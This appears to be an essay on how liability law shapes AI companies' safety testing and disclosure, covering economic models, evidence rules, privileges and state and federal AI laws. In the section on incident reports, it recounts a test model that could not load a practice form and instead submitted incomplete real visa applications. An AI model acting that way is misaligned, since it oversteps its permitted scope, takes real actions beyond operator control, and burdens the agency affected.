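Companies have less reason to test for risks if they are liable only for the ones they know about. Suppose a company skips a $2 million test that would have prevented a $10 million loss to its users. If it is liable only for known risks, it saves the $2 million and its users bear the loss. If it is also liable for risks it should have known about, a court can ask whether a careful company would have run the test. It would have, because the test cost less than the loss, so skipping it was careless. If the test had cost $12 million, skipping it would have been reasonable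 and the company would have owed nothing.

The economist Steven Shavell reached similar conclusions with a general model in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In his model, strict liability leads companies to learn about risks whenever the knowledge is worth its cost, because they bear the whole loss. Under negligence, companies have the right incentive if the court asks whether they should have found out about the risk, but under other versions of the rule they may learn too little or too much. They may learn too much because a company that meets the legal standard owes nothing, so knowing how to meet it can be worth more to the company than to society.

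In principle, then, the usual "should have known" standard already removes the reward for ignorance, except in claims like negligent entrustment.

The table also assumes that injured people always win when the law is on their side. Suppose instead that people hurt by an untested product can prove their case only one time in ten. If the company skips the test, its expected cost falls to $1 million under both of the stricter rules, less than the $2 million it would spend on testing and repair. With these figures, the company tests only if victims would win more than one time in five.

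Juries can further discourage testing by punishing a company that tested. Suppose the repair prevents only $40 million of the $50 million in injuries. The company took reasonable care and should owe nothing for the remaining $10 million. If jurors who read the test report wrongly hold the company liable half the time, that adds an expected $1 million to the cost of testing. The company would then test only if victims of an untested product won more than 30% of their cases.

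### Chemicals that nobody tested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and held negligence and product liability law partly responsible, largely because plaintiffs are unlikely to be able to prove their case. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. Usually only the manufacturer is in a good position to do that research, and if it does none, the claim fails.

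Researchers cannot obtain some of the missing knowledge because they cannot ethically test a suspected poison on people. Wagner objects that courts also make plaintiffs bear uncertainty that a manufacturer could have removed with ordinary tests. Government testing did not fill the gap. By 1987, federal researchers had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years.

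Testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Many states protect a company that did state-of-the-art research from liability for hazards that only later science revealed, but others do not, and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. New Jersey's highest court allowed this defence in a drug case in 1984 and refused it in an asbestos case two years later. A company whose research falls slightly short of the standard loses the protection, and the plaintiff can use the company's results against it. Wagner proposed to reverse this incentive against testing by letting courts presume, in suitable cases, that a product caused the injury if its maker had not done basic tests.

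Wagner also makes this point in response to Shavell. Under strict liability, a company that doesn't know its product's risks pays only if someone else can show that the product caused the harm, and for most chemicals no one else has the evidence. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) adds that many corporations, particularly in the biomedical field, have postponed or reduced liability by controlling the research on which claims depend.

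The 80% figure reflects more than the effect of liability. Wagner also blames the cost of tests, the fact that customers can rarely tell a tested chemical from an untested one, and the difficulty regulators had in demanding research. Still, the figure fits the theory, and it is hard to believe, given that figure, that fear of lawsuits alone produces enough testing.

The argument applies only to harms that take years to appear or have many possible causes. Wagner accepts that victims can prove immediate injuries much more easily. Bad advice from a chatbot, unlike exposure to asbestos, usually leaves a transcript. An AI company therefore gains little by not testing for dangerous answers about medicines, at least where victims can get the logs. It may gain much more by not studying whether a year of daily conversation makes lonely people lonelier, because no single transcript could prove that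 and few outsiders have the data.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Lawmakers might respond by requiring companies to publish whatever they find. Economists have shown that this requirement can lead companies to test less, even if nobody sues.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined sellers who can test their products for free. If sellers may keep results to themselves, customers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and got a bad result. Sellers with good results publish them, those with middling results follow to avoid being taken for the worst, and nearly all sellers end up testing and disclosing. If the law requires sellers to publish everything they learn, customers know that a silent seller has not tested and treat its product as average. The seller may prefer that to the risk of having to publish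 a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider costly tests. As an invented example, suppose half of all products are safe and half are risky. A company earns $12 million if customers know its product is safe, $6 million if they know it is risky, and $8 million if they know nobody has tested it. If the company must disclose test results, it earns an average of $9 million by testing. The test is therefore worth $1 million to the company, the difference between $9 million and the $8 million it earns without testing.

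When disclosure is voluntary, customers cannot tell whether a silent company hasn't tested its product or is hiding a bad result, so suppose a silent company earns $7 million. A company that tests earns $12 million if its product is safe, and $7 million if the product is risky and it stays silent, for an average of $9.5 million. The test is now worth $2.5 million, so a company would buy a $2 million test, but only if it could hide a bad result.

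Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure of test results can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers every result that exists, while voluntary disclosure leads to more results but lets companies hide the bad ones. They reach the same conclusion under negligence. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because companies compensate everyone they injure, so customers need not care how risky a product is.

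Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out the main reason to test a chatbot, which is to fix it, because companies in the model decide how carefully to make their products before they learn the risks. It also covers only how a bad test result affects sales, not how the result could be used as evidence in court. The model therefore cannot show that negligence law discourages testing, though it does show that requiring disclosure without requiring testing can backfire. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly. Actual testing rules have gaps. American manufacturers, for example, had to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

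Liability insurance can also make ignorance attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, model businesses that do not know whether their activity is dangerous. A business that learns its activity is dangerous must pay for more precautions or a higher premium, while one that never finds out can insure at the average price, so a cautious business may prefer not to know. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurers usually renew policies every year and charge more after bad losses, which restores part of the incentive to be careful.

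### Whether openness protects a company

The opposite view is that a company with good records is easier to defend. Kierans and colleagues argue that transparency lowers responsible developers' exposure to liability, drawing on nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their most direct evidence is Decker and Rauhut's research on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of how an operator manages its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

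This is weak evidence about AI because it consists of professional opinion and comparisons between industries, without figures for what open and secretive companies paid. Regulators also require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to keep records, and American law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. An AI company that volunteers a bad result has no such requirement or cap. The claim depends heavily on the word "responsible" and is most convincing for a company that acts on what it finds.

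Disclosing a danger can also reduce the number of people it hurts. Polinsky and Shavell note that if customers can protect themselves, a company under strict liability has reason to reveal even bad news about its product, since it pays for the injuries customers fail to avoid. A specific warning can also shift responsibility to a professional customer, as with the pharmacy chain.

The law can also penalize silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study companies whose investors can sue them for hiding bad news. They find that stricter liability may be an efficient way to get companies to disclose information, though it also leads them to disclose less good news, because investors start to take silence as a good sign. An AI company faces something similar when a plaintiff alleges failure to warn. Liability for concealing risks encourages the company to disclose what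 it knows, but liability for known risks discourages it from looking for them. It can satisfy both only by testing for risks, fixing them and warning about them.

Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers have counted the lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. But lawsuits did not increase after the hospitals began disclosing errors, as many doctors had feared they would.

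Many American states have tried a narrower approach, with apology laws that stop patients from using a doctor's expression of regret as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found in 2019 that these laws did not reduce malpractice liability. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit, and the average payment rose. The likely reason is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong, and their lawyers can then find other proof. An injured user could learn of a problem from a system card in the same way, even if a court refused to admit the card as evidence. Michigan's hospitals offered money when they disclosed errors, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

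A third example comes from the chemical industry. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to limit fines for companies that handed over evidence of serious hazards they should already have reported. Companies submitted more than 10,000 reports. They already had this evidence but had withheld it from the regulator until the fines became predictable.

The clearest sign that liability changes what people write down comes from data breaches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people in the cyber insurance business and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting recommendations in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that there is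 no reason to think AI will be different.

### What AI companies publish

The longest record of openness among AI developers is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to Stanford updating its criteria in 2025. Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

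It is hard to attribute that pattern to lawsuits. The 2025 index came out before most of the suits over injured chatbot users, and companies open to the same American suits had very different scores. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses score considerably higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Fear of consumer lawsuits could explain this, but so could business customers' requests for documents. The gap is widest for information about how companies build their models, such as their training data, and that information matters more in copyright suits than in injury claims.

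Chinese developers probably worry less about American juries, so if fear of American-style lawsuits were the main reason developers don't publish safety results, one would expect Chinese companies to publish more than their American rivals. China Economic Review, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results...* (2026), reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result of their own, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately.

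American companies usually publish something, though sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that same month that most leading models came with some mixture of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards. But labs often test different things, or run the same test with different tools and settings, so readers struggle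 to compare the results.

OpenAI has continued to publish safety data while facing lawsuits. It published its estimate of how many users were suicidal two months after the Raines sued. In November 2026, with dozens of suits pending, it released error rates for a tool that detects sexual images of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this rare in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque detectors whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish error rates. The first company to do so gives critics and plaintiffs a number to quote that they lack for its competitors. These examples don't show what OpenAI may have decided not to publish or test.

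Companies can also limit what outsiders discover. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none fully protected independent researchers who test models in good faith. Their terms of service forbade much of this work, including jailbreaking a model to study threats to national security, and some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. The brief attributes this partly to fear of exposing faults. The terms also have a legitimate purpose, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Whatever its motive, a company that bans outside testing will find it harder to persuade a jury that nobody could have known about a fault.

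### Other reasons for silence

Some secrecy would continue even if nobody could sue. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data on how quickly its models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. That concern has nothing to do with injured users, so making such material inadmissible in court would not have changed the decision. The stated reason may not be the whole reason, however, since a company is unlikely to announce that it is withholding information on its lawyers' advice.

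Developers also commonly withhold test results for security reasons, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers as well as customers. Others may not want to pay for careful documentation while they are racing to release the next model.

Consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces in the United States, creates a different kind of liability. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC can obtain such records without an injured plaintiff, so keeping them private protects a company less than it once might have.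 This power also gives a cautious lawyer another reason to prefer that staff write little down.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and Florida makes a similar claim in accusing OpenAI of exaggerating its testing. This kind of liability may discourage publication more directly than negligence does, because a company can avoid misdescribing its testing by not describing it at all. The risk is greatest for general assurances, such as a statement that a model went through rigorous safety testing. Regulators have much less to call deceptive when a company publishes the number of conversations it tested, how long they were and how many went wrong.

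## Rules that separate disclosure from blame

A company that publishes exact failure rates may satisfy a regulator but also give future plaintiffs useful evidence. Hospitals, airlines and manufacturers had this problem before AI companies did, and judges and lawmakers have tried several solutions. Some rules keep a document from the jury but let the injured person read it. Others let the company withhold the document altogether, and some recent bills would bar the lawsuit if the company published enough.

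### Repairs after an accident

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a plaintiff from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Suppose a homework chatbot gives a pupil a dangerous answer on Monday and the company installs a better filter on Friday. His family cannot offer the new filter as proof that the company was careless on Monday. Without the rule, the company's lawyers might advise it to leave the old filter in place. The family can still cite the new filter for other purposes, such as proving that a better filter was feasible if the company denies it.

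The rule covers the repair but usually not the investigation that led to it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that Bell had run after a crash, because a test reveals a fault but does not fix it. The rule also does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the records before trial.

The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence covers only what a company does after the plaintiff's injury. If the company repairs a fault in March, a person hurt in February cannot use the repair to prove carelessness, but a person hurt in April can use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. A chatbot company changes its system every few weeks, so almost every repair will come before some user's injury.

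California has its own version of the rule, and many of the suits against OpenAI are in its state courts. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle maker had switched from aluminium to iron gearboxes after an accident. The state Supreme Court let the plaintiff use the change to support a strict liability claim, reasoning that a mass producer would not forgo an improvement and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of the change from a jury. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced after Adam Raine's death might therefore be inadmissible on his parents' negligence claims but admissible on their strict liability claims in the same trial. The GPT-5 system card reports a test, so the rule would probably not exclude it on either type of claim.

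### Privileges for self-criticism

A privilege protects a company more, because the company can withhold the document from the plaintiff. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a suit over a patient's death, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to make the hospital hand over minutes of meetings where its doctors had reviewed the case. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising one another frankly if their remarks could become evidence in a malpractice suit. Lawyers have since argued for a general "self-critical analysis" privilege, with little success.

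In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover routine safety reviews from before an accident. Companies have many reasons to hold such reviews without the privilege, above all to avoid lawsuits. A developer's evaluation of a model before release looks much like a routine safety review. The privilege is not available in California's own courts, because a state appeal court held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that only the legislature can create privileges.

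Some companies therefore have their lawyers commission the investigation. American courts usually protect documents from disclosure if a party prepares them because it expects a lawsuit. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In May 2020 a judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. Mandiant had already been on retainer to the bank for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

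Tests before release are even harder to protect this way, since a developer runs them to decide whether the model is ready. An investigation after a death is more likely to be protected if lawyers direct it and few people read the findings, but then the engineers who could prevent the next death may not read them either. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still obtain the chat logs and have her own expert test the model.

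### Aviation, hospitals and medical devices

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report close calls to NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not use the reports for punishment. If the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days, the agency normally waives the penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and they do not stop an injured passenger from suing.

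A separate federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. Without that bar, a judge could admit the board's conclusions as official findings, as the Supreme Court allowed for the Navy's report in *Beech Aircraft*. The board's regulations exempt its investigators' factual reports, so a victim's family can use those to prove the aircraft's speed and the state of its engines, but has to hire its own experts to explain the cause. The NTSB also investigates some road crashes, including one in 2018 in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but no comparable board investigates chatbots.

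The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 draws a similar line between facts and analysis. If a hospital sends its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, that analysis is privileged. Patients keep their right to their medical records, and the Act does not protect documents that exist separately from the reporting system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act also does not protect incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep.

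This Act could cover some AI failures. If a model the hospital bought leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, the hospital can send its review of the mistake to the safety organisation, which may notice the same fault at 30 other hospitals. The patient can still obtain the faulty summary. The model's developer is not a healthcare provider, so the privilege does not cover its own tests.

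Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most of these reports. Under the FDA's rule 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and the maker may deny that it did. An injured person can still use the published reports to argue that the maker had notice. A federal statute gives hospitals more protection by keeping their reports out of private lawsuits, unless the hospital knew that the information was false. These rules apply to an AI diagnostic tool that the FDA regulates as a device, but not normally to a general assistant, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

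### California, New York and Illinois

None of the new state laws on advanced AI has a rule like these. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can contain all of this. A developer may redact trade secrets or information that would endanger security, but it must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

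A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation. But section 5(c) provides that the Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. She cannot get an incident report from the state through a records request, but nothing in the Act stops her from demanding the developer's copy during a lawsuit. The published list of intended uses may also help her, since it is the developer's account of what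 it expected people to do with the model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the Act's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 is also narrow. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers do not have to publish how their models respond to suicidal teenagers or how often they recommend the wrong dose of medicine. Even for catastrophic risks, each developer writes its own framework and can be penalized for breaking it, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

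New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and large developers will have to publish and follow their risk frameworks. Developers must also report incidents to a new state office. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for a report as California requires: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. In *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, Morrison Foerster gave a reporting deadline of 72 hours and maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act gives injured people no right to sue for a breach of its reporting duties, but it does not abolish their ordinary negligence claims.

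Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the statement Hochul made when she first signed the New York law. The statement explained that a developer reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The developer could later offer that description as evidence of what it did not know at the time, and the plaintiff could answer that it should have found out.

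Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, and Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. Audits give developers a reason other than lawsuits to look for problems, although the auditor's report could also become evidence.

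All three laws may be short-lived. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws and put a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Federal and European incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. Officials responded quickly, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them.

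Those practices cover near misses and cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so gets past its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. This is much wider than SB 53, under which most reportable incidents involve death, injury or enormous damage. Under the practices, companies should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the cause. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff would want. An agency's voluntary guidance cannot grant immunity from state negligence law, so a company that follows it can still be sued.

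People who study reporting disagree about how much companies should worry that their reports will be used against them in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicts that a reporting requirement would be hard to enact if it exposed companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which proposed the database, replies that a company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have documents showing that it took care. Both can be right, since a report mainly hurts a company that did nothing about what it found. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, wants reporting of lower-risk events to be voluntary and warns that broad mandatory rules may discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble.

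Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model's systemic risks, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks. Officials must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information.

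The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as death or damage to critical infrastructure, so near misses do not clearly count. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes gaps in reporting partly to uncertainty about the scope of the duty. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not disclosed whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

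The AI Act does not change people's rights to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive strengthens them by letting a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. An injured European may therefore find it easier to get a developer's test results from a court than from the AI Office.

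### Securities filings

Investors can force disclosure as well. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the main risks to their business. Anthropic filed its first such disclosure, a Form S-1, in October 2026. If a filing omits something important or describes it misleadingly, shareholders can sue.

A company cannot safely present a danger as hypothetical once it has happened. Google discovered in 2018 that a fault in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, and an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Fearing this, its parent company, Alphabet, kept quiet and assured investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a shareholder lawsuit over those statements to proceed.

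Securities disclosure leaves out most of what an injured user would want to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court judged the importance of an uncertain event by weighing its probability against its magnitude. This resembles the Hand formula, except that magnitude here means the effect on the company. An injury costing $10 million is about 0.03% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue is $30 billion, so investors may never hear of it unless it points to a much larger problem.

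Federal law also protects forecasts by companies whose shares already trade, provided that they warn of the important things that could go wrong. This exchange of protection for disclosure helps to explain why filings contain pages of standard warnings that few investors read. Those warnings are no more useful to a plaintiff than the generic risk lists in system cards.

### Immunity in exchange for publication

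The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer AI developers a larger bargain. A developer would be immune from suits over errors its system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's standing instructions, and tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would not be immune if it was reckless or committed fraud.

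Lummis's main reason is that professionals should check what they use. According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for their advice and would have the information to choose their tools well. This resembles the rule that lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient. But a drug maker must usually warn of dangers it should have known about, while the bill requires warnings only about known ones. A patient whose doctor reasonably relied on the model could end up with nobody to sue.

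The deadlines in the bill show the weakness. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its model drops allergies from summaries of patients' notes. It has 30 days to update its documents. If a doctor relies on a faulty summary on 20 March and a patient is hurt, the developer is still immune unless it was reckless. If the same thing happens in late April and the developer has published nothing, the patient can sue, provided that the missing update caused the harm. The 30 days never start for a developer that doesn't look for the fault and so doesn't discover it. The bill also defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers many harms for which negligence law would hold the developer responsible.

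AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for the bill, which does not appear to have moved since its introduction. An Illinois bill from February 2026, SB 3444, attracted far more attention. It would have protected developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. As PPC Land describes it, a developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

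OpenAI supported the bill, and a company spokesperson argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Weil told Fortune (2026) that publication was "a very weak requirement" for nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence about this bill because the question, as Wisor described it, left out what companies would have to do in return for the exemption.

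Weil's objection is stronger, because the bill would reward a developer for having a protocol whether or not the protocol was any good. Van der Merwe and colleagues add a reason for caution about any such shield. Rules fall behind a fast-moving technology, and companies can lobby one regulator more easily than they can influence many courts, so juries should remain able to require more than the rules do. A supporter could answer that developers now publish partly by choice and may stop if each report costs them money in court. That would justify protecting the reports, but not excusing the carelessness they describe. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 instead. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would go the opposite way by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

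### Who gets the facts, and who still has a reason to look

A good rule would let the injured person find out what happened while preserving the company's incentive to investigate first. Existing and proposed rules vary in how well they do this.

| Device | Can the injured person get the facts? | Does the company keep a reason to look? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 407 | Yes, though the jury may not hear about the repair | Yes, and less reason to delay a repair |
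| Self-critical analysis privilege | The underlying facts, but not the company's analysis | Yes, where a court accepts the privilege |
| Lawyer-directed testing | The underlying facts, but not the report if the protection holds | Yes, but engineers may not learn the results |
| NTSB bar | Yes, but not the board's conclusions as evidence | Yes, because liability is unchanged |
| Patient safety privilege | Medical records, but not the hospital's analysis | Yes |
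| Device reports to the FDA | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, though a new finding may create a duty to report |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks in summary, and the rest only by suing | Yes, strongest for catastrophic risks |
| RISE Act | Known failures, but usually no claim against the developer | Little, because only discovered failures need publishing |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The published reports, but no claim for mere carelessness | Less, for the largest disasters |

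The patient safety law is probably the best model for AI incidents, because it protects discussion of an event without hiding the facts. An AI version could let companies send analyses of near misses to an independent body that shares the lessons, while plaintiffs could still obtain test results, logs and ordinary business records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, lists the legal framework among the choices that designers of such a system would have to make.

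A company's safety analysis is sometimes the best evidence of what it knew. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that others at the company overruled them. A broad privilege for internal safety discussions would hide any such recommendation, and with it the difference between an honest misjudgement and a decision to ignore a warning. Any privilege would therefore have to exclude the records staff create while deciding what to do about a particular user or release, and cover only a later review that the company sends to the outside body. Companies would still worry about the excluded records, but a jury needs those records most.
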